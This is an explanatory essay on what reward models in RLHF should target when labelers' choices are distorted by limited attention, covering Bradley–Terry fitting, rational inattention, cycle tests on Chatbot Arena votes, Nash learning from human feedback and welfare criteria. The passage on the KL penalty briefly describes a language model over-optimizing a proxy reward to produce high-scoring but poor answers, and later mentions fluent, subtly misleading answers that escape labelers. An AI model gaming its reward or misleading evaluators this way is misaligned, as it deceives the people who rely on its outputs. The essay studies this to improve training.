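# What a reward model should target when human choices are distorted by limited attention

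## How reward models learn from choices, and what limited attention does to those choices

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI system's outputs. To train one, developers have human labelers read two outputs, usually answers to the same question, and record which is better. They fit the reward model to predict these choices, then use its scores to train a second model, the chatbot or agent that people will use. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI credited RLHF in its announcement of ChatGPT, and the method is still a standard part of building language models.

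People choose with limited attention. A labeler with forty comparisons to finish may prefer the answer that reads better and not notice that its key number is wrong. Given an hour and the relevant documents, the same labeler might choose the other answer. Developers therefore have to decide what the reward model should recover, called the target, which may differ from the data they fit the model to. If the target is what people would have judged with more time, a reward model could predict every choice correctly and still miss it.

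### From comparisons to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Last, they have the language model generate answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the second step and another 31,000 prompts for the third.

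In that last step the developers look for the language model that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the reward model's score. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and τ sets how heavily the developers penalize drift from the starting model. They include the penalty because r only approximates what they care about, and a language model trained too hard to maximize r ends up producing answers that score well but are not good. Human judgment enters this expression only through r, so if r is wrong about what people value, training will push the language model toward that error.

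To get r from comparisons, developers need an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, this becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

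The log odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) equal the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even split. A difference of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring item, and a difference of 4 means about 98%. Only differences matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

To fit a reward model, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single score, r, and train the combined model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. In some labeling interfaces, labelers also rate how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a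 winner and a loser. The only remaining evidence of how much better one kind of answer is comes from how often labelers choose it. If they prefer it to another kind 55% of the time, the best-fitting difference in score is 0.2, and if they prefer it 98% of the time, the difference is about 4.

Lambert reports that most preference tuning of language models still relies on Bradley–Terry. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, keeps the same link between choices and reward differences. Switching to it therefore doesn't avoid the error if that link is wrong.

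### What a labeler can miss

There is good reason to suspect that limited attention distorts the comparisons used to train reward models. Companies usually buy these comparisons from data vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches under contract, and researchers have found several regular biases in them. Labelers put too much weight on how an answer begins. They also favor long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's stated beliefs. Not all of these biases come from inattention, since a labeler may notice flattery and like it. But people fall back on length and formatting when checking the substance would take too long.

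Economists distinguish two forms of inattention. A person can fail to notice an option, or can notice the option but miss something about it. Caplin (2016) gives an example of the first in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. When someone picks an orange from a bowl that also holds an apple, we learn something quite different depending on whether they saw the apple. Models of the consideration set, the options a person attends to, address this form. The theory of rational inattention addresses the second. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the decision maker is aware of every available action but may not know its exact characteristics.

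For reward models, missed features are a bigger concern than missed options. A shopper faces hundreds of products and never sees most of them, but a labeler compares only two outputs, both on the screen, and cannot overlook one short of skipping it entirely. The labeler can easily overlook a feature of an output, such as an invented citation in the fourth paragraph, a bug in a branch of code that seldom runs, or a plan's harmful consequence two years later.

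Gabaix (2018), in *Behavioral Inattention*, describes this kind of mistake with a single number, m, which runs from 0 for no attention to 1 for full attention. If x is the true value of a feature and x′ is the default value that comes to mind without thought, a person acts as if the feature were worth m·x + (1 − m)·x′. Suppose a $100 item has a $20 shipping charge that is easy to miss, and the buyer's default for shipping is zero. A buyer with m = 0.44 behaves as if the total were $108.80. That value of m is the average across the studies in Gabaix's survey, which found higher attention where more money was at stake. Those studies concern things like taxes, add-on charges and the mileage of used cars, so we can't assume that 0.44 holds for labelers. But the form of the mistake carries over well, because someone who does not check a citation usually assumes it is fine rather than treating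 it as an open question.

### Choice when attention has a price

According to the theory of rational inattention, introduced by the economist Christopher Sims, even a conscientious labeler may leave something unchecked because checking takes effort, and people check only as far as the benefit justifies that effort. The theory also yields an exact formula for the resulting choices, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry.

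Let ω be the facts that bear on the comparison, such as whether the citation is real. The labeler starts with beliefs μ(ω) about those facts and chooses between two outputs, a = 1 and a = 0, for a payoff of u(a, ω). A strategy is a set of probabilities π(a|ω), the chance of choosing a when the facts are ω. Averaging these over the starting beliefs gives π̄(a), the overall chance of choosing a, as assessed before any checking.

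A labeler who checks nothing chooses in the same way whatever the facts, so π(a|ω) = π̄(a). A careful labeler's choices depend on the facts. Mutual information measures how strong that dependence is:

I = Σ μ(ω) π(a|ω) log[π(a|ω) / π̄(a)], summing over ω and a

The labeler picks the strategy that maximizes expected payoff minus the cost of information, with κ as the price per unit:

Σ μ(ω) π(a|ω) u(a, ω) − κ I

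Matějka and McKay justify using mutual information to measure effort by imagining a labeler who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each taking the same effort. The expected number of questions is then proportional to the mutual information. They also prove that a labeler acting optimally never gathers two different pieces of evidence that lead to the same choice, since telling them apart would be wasted effort. The problem can therefore be stated using only facts and choices, without describing what the labeler saw in between.

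Now raise π(a|ω) by a little. Expected payoff goes up at the rate μ(ω) u(a, ω). The information term I goes up at the rate μ(ω) log[π(a|ω) / π̄(a)]. (Differentiating also produces a +1 from π and a −1 from π̄, and these cancel.) The two choice probabilities must add up to one for each ω, and this constraint contributes a multiplier λ(ω) that is the same for both choices. At the optimum, then,

μ(ω) u(a, ω) − κ μ(ω) log[π(a|ω) / π̄(a)] + λ(ω) = 0

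Divide by κμ(ω) and rearrange:

log π(a|ω) = log π̄(a) + u(a, ω)/κ + λ(ω)/(κμ(ω))

Write this equation once for a = 1 and once for a = 0, and subtract. The last term is identical in both, so it disappears:

log[π(1|ω) / π(0|ω)] = log[π̄(1) / π̄(0)] + (1/κ) · [u(1, ω) − u(0, ω)]

This generalized logit holds whenever the labeler gives both choices some positive probability. The payoff difference is multiplied by 1/κ, so choices track the facts closely when information is easy to acquire and weakly when it is hard to acquire. The labeler's prior leaning is a separate term that does not depend on the facts, and it influences the decision more as information becomes harder to acquire. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on choices as halving κ, so higher stakes reduce the influence of prior beliefs.

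If the labeler has no reason beforehand to favor either output, then π̄(1) = π̄(0), the first term is zero, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with rewards equal to payoffs divided by κ. If κ is also the same in every comparison, the only harm limited attention does is to shrink all the scores by a common factor. The problem is that κ varies between comparisons. A labeler can spot a spelling mistake at a glance but has to search a database to confirm a legal citation. Paying labelers by the comparison makes the problem worse, because each minute of checking then costs them money.

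Xing carries this structure over to reward learning in a simpler form. Let R* be the deliberative reward: the value a labeler would give an output after processing all the relevant information under the intended criterion. Let Δ* be the difference in R* between the two outputs. Then

log odds of the choice = η + βΔ*

The nonnegative attention multiplier β replaces 1/κ and scales how strongly the difference in deliberative reward, Δ*, affects choices. When β = 0, the labels carry no information about Δ*. The default term η replaces the prior leaning and also covers the effects of on-screen order, format, salience and habit.

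The simpler equation does not follow from the derivation, and Xing describes it as "motivated by rather than derived from" the generalized logit. The logit gives the probability of a choice for a particular state of the facts, whereas a dataset may mix many states, and an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Also, a labeler who knew from the start which output was better would choose it every time, which the logit does not allow. Xing identifies one setting where the equation is exact, in which the facts about a given pair are settled but not yet known to the labeler, the labeler's payoff matches the intended criterion, and the probabilities are conditional on those facts. Elsewhere the equation is a modeling assumption, though a fairly weak one, since β can be low because the labeler is hurried, inexpert or bored, and the labeler need not have weighed costs and benefits rationally.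 Because the equation is this flexible, comparison labels alone cannot in general separate β, η and Δ*.

### Hidden differences and close ones

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one of two answers to a medical question gives a dangerous dose, and the gap in deliberative reward between them is 4. The error is in a table within the answer that labelers rarely check, so β is 0.05. In another comparison, two summaries of a news story are almost equally good, with a gap of 0.2, and labelers can see everything that matters, so β is 1. This report's table adds a version of the medical case in which labelers check the dose properly, and another in which the dangerous answer is also longer and labelers lean toward length.

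| Comparison | Δ* | β | η | Log odds | Share choosing the better output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, rarely checked | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Two similar summaries | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Wrong dose, properly checked | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Wrong dose in the longer answer, rarely checked | 4 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 43% |

The rarely checked dose and the similar summaries produce the same 55% split. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both pairs a reward difference of 0.2, although the true gap is twenty times as large for the dose pair. More labels of the same kind only make the 0.2 estimate more precise. Training on those scores discourages the dangerous dose no more than the slightly duller summary. If labelers also favor longer answers, most of them choose the dangerous one, and the fitted reward difference has the wrong sign.

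Xing calls the summaries "hard because close" and the unchecked dose "hard because hidden". Caplin traces this distinction to the economists Block and Marschak, who asked in 1960 why a man might sometimes choose one of two desirable objects and sometimes the other. He may have trouble perceiving their characteristics, or he may know them perfectly well and like the two objects about equally. Block and Marschak called these two causes perceptibility and desirability, and saw that economists could not tell them apart with ordinary economic data, which record only what people choose.

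How much this matters for AI depends on which differences labelers overlook. If they mostly miss trivial ones, developers lose little. Xing argues instead that the flaws that matter most for safety, such as an answer that is fluent but subtly misleading, are hard to notice. This is plausible but has not yet been measured. One simple argument for it is that training on human choices first removes the flaws labelers can see at a glance.

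### Better for whom, and in what sense

The definition of R* depends on "the intended criterion", and people who agree entirely about attention can still disagree about that criterion. Much of the relevant theory comes from welfare economics, where "welfare" may mean what a person chooses, what is best by that person's own standards, or how good the person's experience is.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility from experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, and economists infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of living through the outcome. In the paper's example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Every morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have equal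 decision utility even though the one that shocks has lower experienced utility.

Asking people afterwards does not settle the matter either. The same article reports an experiment on 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in half of them for about an extra minute. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less so than what had come just before. The patients who had the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as less bad. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat may similarly be an inaccurate measure of how the whole chat went.

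The remaining sense, what is best by a person's own standards, is familiar from the debate on nudges, which are small changes in how officials or firms present options. The usual test of a nudge is whether it leaves people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) defends that test in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* but grants that it is somewhat ambiguous. One difficulty is that a person's judgment may differ before a choice, just after it and a year later.

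The three senses can conflict in a single conversation. A novelist asks a chatbot about a draft and picks the warm reply over the severe one. On reflection, the novelist would rate the severe reply higher, because they want above all to write a good book, but reading it would still ruin their afternoon. Limited attention explains only the gap between the choice and the considered rating. Full attention would not make the severe reply pleasant. Kahneman and colleagues apply their measure only where a separate value judgment has made experience the relevant standard.

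Deliberative reward is closest to the sense based on a person's own standards, but the person whose standards count is often not the one choosing. In Xing's definition, the criterion belongs to the principal, the party that commissions the labels. Professional workforces produce the comparison data for the most popular models, working from long written instructions. A labeler comparing two answers to a stranger's question about a tax return has no stake in the return and is guessing which answer would serve the stranger better, under rules that a third party wrote. Lambert lists as an open question whether such workers follow the instructions or their own values. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert also asks whether labels from a workplace carry over to the system's eventual users.

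Economic arguments for deferring to people's choices carry over only partly to reward models. Many of them assume that people know their own interests or have a right to decide their own affairs. Companies collect some comparisons from users, as when a ChatGPT user sees two replies to their own question and clicks on one. The arguments apply well to that user, but much less well to a hired labeler, whose choice deserves weight mainly to the extent that it is accurate.

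### The question and five answers

There are five main answers to the question of what a reward model should recover when labelers' choices differ from what they would judge best after weighing everything relevant.

- The reward model should predict the choices people actually make, and developers should not second-guess them.
- Developers should take guidance only where choices agree across circumstances that ought not to matter, such as the order of the outputs (economists call these ancillary conditions), and should leave the other pairs unranked.
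- Developers should model how attention shaped the choices and use that model to infer the preference behind them.
- The target should be the judgment people would reach after careful thought with the relevant information in front of them, even if no recorded choice expresses it.
- There may be no underlying preference to recover, because people sometimes form their preferences in the act of choosing, and developers would then have to justify a target on other grounds.

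## The case for targeting the choices people actually make

The idea that an analyst should take people's choices as given has a long history in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the aim was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left that person better off. Economists had been explaining purchases by utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could observe, and Samuelson wanted a theory that did not need it.

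Suppose bread and apples cost $1 each, and a shopper buys 6 loaves and 2 apples for $8. Later, bread costs $2 and apples cost 50 cents, and the same shopper spends $13 on 3 loaves and 14 apples. The old basket would also cost $13 at the new prices, so the shopper could have bought it again but chose a different one. By the standard of their own choices, they are therefore no worse off than before, and we can tell this without asking how they feel.

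The theory is also testable, because choices can contradict one another. A shopper's choices form a cycle if she takes basket A when B is affordable, B when C is affordable, and C when A is affordable. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases fits a consumer who maximizes some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if the purchases contain no such cycle in which at least one rejected basket was cheaper than the one chosen. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that grew out of this theorem.

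In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend the most uncompromising version of this tradition. They argue that a new theory inspired by brain scans or facts about attention adds to economics only if it predicts new choices, in which case ordinary choice data can test it. They also argue that in standard economics, calling x better for a person than y just means that the person would choose x over y. In their view, economists who try to correct people's objectives are doing a therapist's job.

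Targeting the choices people actually make can still reflect a view about welfare. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) distinguishes two readings of standard welfare economics. On the first, choices matter because they reveal a person's true objectives. On the second, choices give guidance simply "because they are choices", and a utility function only restates them in compact form. Evidence of inattention weakens the first reading, since a distracted choice is a poor sign of a person's objectives, but not the second, which doesn't treat choices as signs of something else.

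### What the argument offers a developer

Targeting the choices people actually make has practical appeal because those choices are on record. Developers can fit the reward model to some of the comparisons and check how well it predicts the rest. To test a claim about deliberative reward in the same way, they would first have to get someone to deliberate.

Deferring to labelers' recorded choices also keeps developers from using their power to replace the labelers' preferences with their own. A developer who sets out to correct labelers' choices needs a theory of which choices are mistakes, and may be tempted to see mistakes wherever they disagree. Suppose labelers prefer short answers and the development team thinks longer ones are more helpful. The team could conclude that the labelers weren't reading carefully, and it might be right. But a team that can draw this conclusion whenever it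 likes can train the system on its own tastes and describe them as the labelers' considered view.

The obvious objection is that the same labelers would choose differently with more time. Gul and Pesendorfer's argument suggests a good reply, giving them more time and recording what they choose. This treats the objection as a testable prediction about behavior in a different situation, which narrows the disagreement considerably. But if the hurried and unhurried choices conflict, a definition of welfare as choice does not rank one above the other, since both are choices.

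Developers who distrust choices would not necessarily do better by measuring happiness. Hausman (2010) argues that happiness is too ambiguous and that welfare economists should stay with the satisfaction of preferences. But even perfectly consistent choices can fail to reflect a person's preferences. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes someone who receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that this person thinks A is better, but the person never read the files and simply likes whatever is on top. The paper's more extreme case is someone whose choices consistently minimize their own happiness, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb. Those choices pass every consistency test, so a utility function can describe them exactly, but it ranks the options in reverse of what the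 person wants.

If a labeler always clicks on the left-hand answer, developers can randomize the order of the answers, which makes the labeler's choices random. They have no such easy remedy for a labeler who judges by length, because the longer answer is longer whichever side it appears on.

Someone who defends targeting actual choices can accept all this and say that the labeler's habit is part of what the labeler chooses. That seems right when the differences are visible and users are choosing for themselves, for instance between a chatty tone and a dry one. But if a reward score only summarizes choices, this defense also depends on the score summarizing them correctly.

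### When scores can reproduce the choices

Write ℓ(A, B) for the log odds that people choose A over B. The Bradley–Terry model requires ℓ(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) for every pair. Now go around a cycle of three outputs and add up:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero. The same is true of a cycle of any length. Xing also proves the converse. If the comparisons link all the outputs together and the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, there are scores that reproduce all the choice probabilities exactly, and these scores are unique up to an added constant. We can find them by setting one output's score to zero and giving every other output the sum of the log odds along a path of comparisons from that output to it. If there are several such paths, they all give the same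 total because the log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

This cycle test is stricter than Afriat's. People who choose A over B, B over C and A over C have a consistent order. But if they choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time (log odds of 1 each), then under Bradley–Terry they must choose A over C 88% of the time (log odds of 2). If they choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

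Limited attention easily produces such a pattern. Uniform attention only rescales the scores, but when the attention multiplier β differs from pair to pair, the log odds of choosing A over B and B over C generally no longer sum to the log odds of choosing A over C.

Passing the test does not show that the scores track deliberative reward. If labelers give each output a fixed bonus for a familiar format, the bonus becomes part of the output's score and every cycle still sums to zero. Let A be better than B by 1 in deliberative reward, let β be 0.5, and let B's format be worth a bonus of 1. Then B scores 0.5 higher than A, and the data are still consistent. A dataset with only two answers to each prompt can't fail the test at all, because it has no cycles within a prompt.

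### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model whether or not the choices pass the cycle test, and the fitting procedure will settle on an answer either way. Xing works out what that answer is when choices are fairly close to even. The fitted scores are approximately the ones that minimize

Σ ρ(i, j) · [ℓ(i, j) − (r(i) − r(j))]²

where ρ(i, j) is the share of all comparisons that involve the pair i and j. In geometric terms this is a weighted projection: among all the patterns of log odds that scores can generate, the fit picks the one nearest to the observed pattern, and it counts heavily sampled pairs for more.

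The squares come from the ordinary training loss. At the best fit, the differences between actual and predicted choice probabilities for each output, weighted by ρ, sum to zero. Near an even split, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4, so a difference in probabilities is about a quarter of the difference in log odds. With this substitution, the conditions for the best fit become those for weighted least squares.

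Xing's example has three outputs, A, B and C, with deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and no default bias. Labelers attend to the three pairs very unevenly. The symbol ε stands for a small positive number.

| Pair | Gap in deliberative reward | Attention multiplier β | Observed log odds | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
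| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

Most labelers choose the better output in every pair. But the cycle sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, not zero, so no scores can reproduce these choices. To find the nearest ones, sample the three pairs equally, set C's score to zero, and call the other two scores x for A and y for B. The fit minimizes

(ε − x + y)² + (ε − x)² + (5ε − y)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so the reward model ranks B above A, even though A is the best output and most people who compared the two chose A.

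B scores high because it easily beats C. Labelers see C's flaws at once when they compare it with B, but the flaws are hard to see when they compare it with A, even though the true gap between A and C is twice as large. The fitting procedure has no information about how visible the flaws were, so it treats B's big win as evidence that B is strong.

The reversal can occur even when ε is not tiny. When ε = 0.4, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. Solving the exact equations gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11. The reward model then predicts that people will choose A over B only 47% of the time.

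The ranking also depends on which pairs the developers collected. The table shows the results of applying the least-squares formula to the same choice probabilities with pairs sampled differently.

| Share of comparisons (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.67ε | 3.33ε | B |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 3ε | 3ε | tie |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 3.14ε | 2.86ε | A |
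| 0%, 50%, 50% | ε | 5ε | B |

In the last row, nobody compares A with B directly, so no cycle remains and the scores fit the data perfectly, but the ranking is still wrong.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) make the same general point in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model's score for a single answer is an implicit comparison with the other answers in the training data, so the score depends on what those answers were.

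This is a serious problem for the claim that targeting choices overrules no one. At ε = 0.4, six in ten people who compared A with B chose A, but the reward model scores B higher. The sampling plan and the fitting procedure together produce this result without any developer deciding to overrule the majority, and a developer who looked only at overall predictive accuracy might not notice.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

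Xing checked whether real choices fail the cycle test using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for the better one. The dataset contains 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped the 31% that were ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The items compared are models, not individual answers, so each log odds figure summarizes many prompts and voters.

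Scores can reproduce all of the variation in the log odds except the part that circulates around cycles, which was 4.2% of the total. Some cyclic variation would appear by chance even if the Bradley–Terry model were right, so Xing fitted that model and used it to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes, keeping the number of votes for each pair the same. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was below 3.5% in 95% of them, so a share as large as 4.2% would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008).

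The result is small but statistically fairly solid. It holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100, but weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for sampling noise. By Xing's approximation, which links this loss to the size of the cyclic part, the corrected figure corresponds to a typical error of roughly two percentage points on an evenly matched pair, which would be acceptable for a chatbot leaderboard.

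Inattention can do serious damage even when the cyclic share is small. A steady bonus for length or formatting adds nothing to the cyclic share, as the format example showed, so the study could not have detected it.

Limited attention is also only one possible cause of the cycles that Xing did find. Pooling different people can produce cycles even when everyone pays full attention. For example, three voters might rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same 2/3 probabilities to show that no scores can fit such a group: each log odds is log 2, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.1,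 rather than the zero that scores require. Pooling different prompts can have a similar effect, since one model may be better at code and another at poetry.

Xing acknowledges that pooling could explain the Arena result, and splits the votes by type of prompt to look for hints. The excess was largest for coding (8.1% against 4.5% expected by chance), where checking an answer takes the most effort, and smaller for creative writing (4.1% against 2.9%). That fits the attention account, but there was no excess for mathematics, where mistakes can also be hard to spot, and the coding result on its own is not statistically significant (p = 0.088). The study is good evidence that no single scale reproduces these votes exactly, but it provides little evidence about the cause.

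A more detailed reward model does not remove the problem, and Dong and colleagues show that it can make the problem worse. A coarse model loses information because it gives many answers the same score. A more detailed model loses less, but it also separates answers whose comparisons form cycles, and no set of scores can fit those cycles. In tests on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

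### Doing without a score

A defender of targeting choices can avoid this problem by dropping the scores. Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the model doesn't have to place answers on a single scale, it can represent cycles, and its prediction for a pair depends very little on which other answers were in the data.

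Without scores there is nothing to maximize in the usual way, so Munos and colleagues set up a game. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that people prefer an answer from language model π to one from language model π′. The goal is the π that does best against its toughest opponent:

π* = the π that maximizes the minimum, over all π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

Since both sides play the same game, the best π wins at least half the time against every alternative. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the method is called Nash learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls the solution a von Neumann winner, a term from voting theory.

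*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) applies the approach to language models that improve by generating and comparing their own answers, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends it to diffusion models, which many image generators use. Several versions of the approach keep the KL penalty from ordinary RLHF.

Nash learning gets the right answer in Xing's example. A beats both B and C by a small margin, so the equilibrium is a model that always produces A. More generally, if labelers share the same deliberative rewards, have no default bias, and pay at least some attention to every pair, then the majority always favors the better output, however narrowly. Nash learning without a KL penalty will therefore find the best output. If limited attention only made real differences fainter, a general preference model would almost completely solve the ranking problem.

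It can also handle disagreement better than a reward model. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three groups of almost equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. A reward model scores one answer slightly higher, and the model trained on it then produces that answer every time. A tiny change in the size of the groups switches the output to a different answer. The Nash solution produces each answer about a third of the time and shifts only slightly as the groups change.

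None of this helps when the majority is wrong. When the wrong dose was in the longer answer, 57% of labelers chose it, and an accurate preference model predicts that same share. If that answer and the safe one are the only candidates, the Nash solution is to give the dangerous one every time. Later work on faster and more reliable algorithms does not change this. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), for example, treats robustness to noise as a central requirement because human data is noisy, but a shared habit of favoring longer answers does not average out over many labels the way random noise does.

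The usual evaluations would not reveal the failure either. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of online posts and had another language model judge which summary was better. This test measures how often a system wins comparisons. Xing similarly notes that a general preference learner may estimate the observed choices perfectly well, including cycles, but that this leaves open whether those choices reveal the underlying difference in deliberative reward.

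Two populations can cast identical votes for different reasons. Suppose that in both, two-thirds of people choose A over B, two-thirds choose B over C, and two-thirds choose C over A. The first population consists of Condorcet's three types of voter in equal numbers, all paying full attention. The Nash solution produces each answer a third of the time, which is a reasonable compromise among them. In the second population, everyone would, on reflection, rank A first and C last, but C is long and confident, and its main error is easy to miss when it appears beside A. The Nash solution is the same, but it now gives people the worst answer a third of the time and the answer they would all judge best only a third of the time.

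Gul and Pesendorfer's definition does not resolve the second case. If "better" just means "chosen", then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, so there is no best answer to train toward. An economist who only wants to predict behavior can stop there, but a developer has to produce some system. The developer can decide to handle conflicting choices with the rule of doing well against the toughest opponent, but that rule does not follow from the choices themselves.

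## The case for trusting choices only where they agree

A labeler who contradicts themselves on some pairs of answers may choose consistently on others. Some economists, such as Robert Sugden, respond to contradictory choices by giving up the assumption of coherent preferences. Bernheim and Rangel take a less drastic approach. They count one option as better than another if a person picks it however the choice is presented, and they leave the two unranked if the pick depends on the presentation.

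Bernheim's lecture *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) gives several reasons to trust this kind of agreement. One is that if someone always picks A over B, and nobody can get them to switch without misleading, confusing or coercing them, then A is probably better for them. Bernheim admits that this rests largely on introspection. Another is the liberal argument that people do worse overall in a society that lets officials second-guess their choices. Like other arguments from self-determination, this one has little force for hired labelers. The first argument has more force, provided the labelers are trying to pick the better answer.

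### Choice situations and P*

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options. The ancillary condition d is a feature of the situation that may affect the person's choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to welfare. For a labeler, X might be two answers and d the side of the screen on which each appears. The analyst also decides which situations to take guidance from. These make up the welfare-relevant domain, which may exclude some situations, such as those in which the person was confused.

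The unambiguous choice relation, P*, is then easy to define:

x P* y if the person never chooses y in any situation in the domain where x is also available

Suppose a labeler compares answers A and B twice, with the positions swapped the second time. If the labeler picks A both times, then A P* B. If the labeler picks the left-hand answer both times, P* does not rank the pair, and A may still be much better. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two left-hand choices would instead give A and B equal scores, as if the labeler thought them equally good.

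Bernheim and Rangel's main example of an undecided case is loosely based on an experiment with jam. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers only one other flavor, whichever flavor that is, but buys nothing when the shop offers thirty. Strawberry beats every other flavor under P*, because the shopper never buys another flavor when strawberry is there. But strawberry and "no jam" are unranked. The shopper may be better off with nothing, as the choice from the full range suggests, or thirty flavors may have been overwhelming, in which case the simpler choices are the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel think it is impossible to tell from the choices alone which is right.

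The approach can still give useful partial answers. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describes someone whose lowest acceptable selling price for two football tickets varies between $50 and $60, depending on how the choice is framed. So using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to this person.

### Why P* has no cycles and cannot be made sharper

Cycles were a serious problem for the view that "better" just means "chosen". P* has no cycles if the domain contains at least one situation for every finite set of options and the person always chooses something.

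Suppose P* had a cycle, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on around to x_N P* x₁. A person choosing from all N options wouldn't choose x₂, because x₁ is available, or x₃, because x₂ is available. The same reasoning rules out every other option, including x₁, because x_N is available. The person would have to choose nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. So P* has no cycles, and every finite set contains at least one option that no other option in the set beats.

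P* often leaves pairs unranked, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that any criterion that ranks more of them would sometimes overrule the person. If a criterion Q ranks x above y and P* does not, then in some situation in the domain the person chose y when x was available, and Q implies that they should have chosen x. Bernheim later added that a criterion should also rank x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available. Only P* meets this requirement without ever overruling the person, because adding a ranking to P* would overrule some choice and removing one would violate Bernheim's requirement.

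In some settings P* amounts to a unanimous vote among a person's "selves", where a self is only a name for how the person chooses under one ancillary condition, such as time pressure. If a labeler ranks three answers A, B, C when hurried and B, A, C with plenty of time, both selves put C last, so A P* C and B P* C, while A and B are unranked. Bernheim and Rangel show that this equivalence holds whenever every set of options can occur in every ancillary condition and the choices within each condition maximize some utility function. If every self ranks x above y, the person never chooses y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, if x P* y, then every self picks x when offered just those two.

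A reward model fitted to the same labels would mostly follow the hurried ranking if 95% of them came from hurried sessions. Under P*, by contrast, careful sessions can block a ranking however few they are. But hurried sessions can also block one, so P* by itself gives careful judgment no priority.

### Which features of a labeling task are ancillary?

An analyst could treat every feature of a situation as part of the options, so that "answer A, shown on the left at 4 p.m." counts as a different option from "answer A, shown on the right at 9 a.m." Choices would then never conflict, but they would also be useless as a guide, because no option would appear in two situations.

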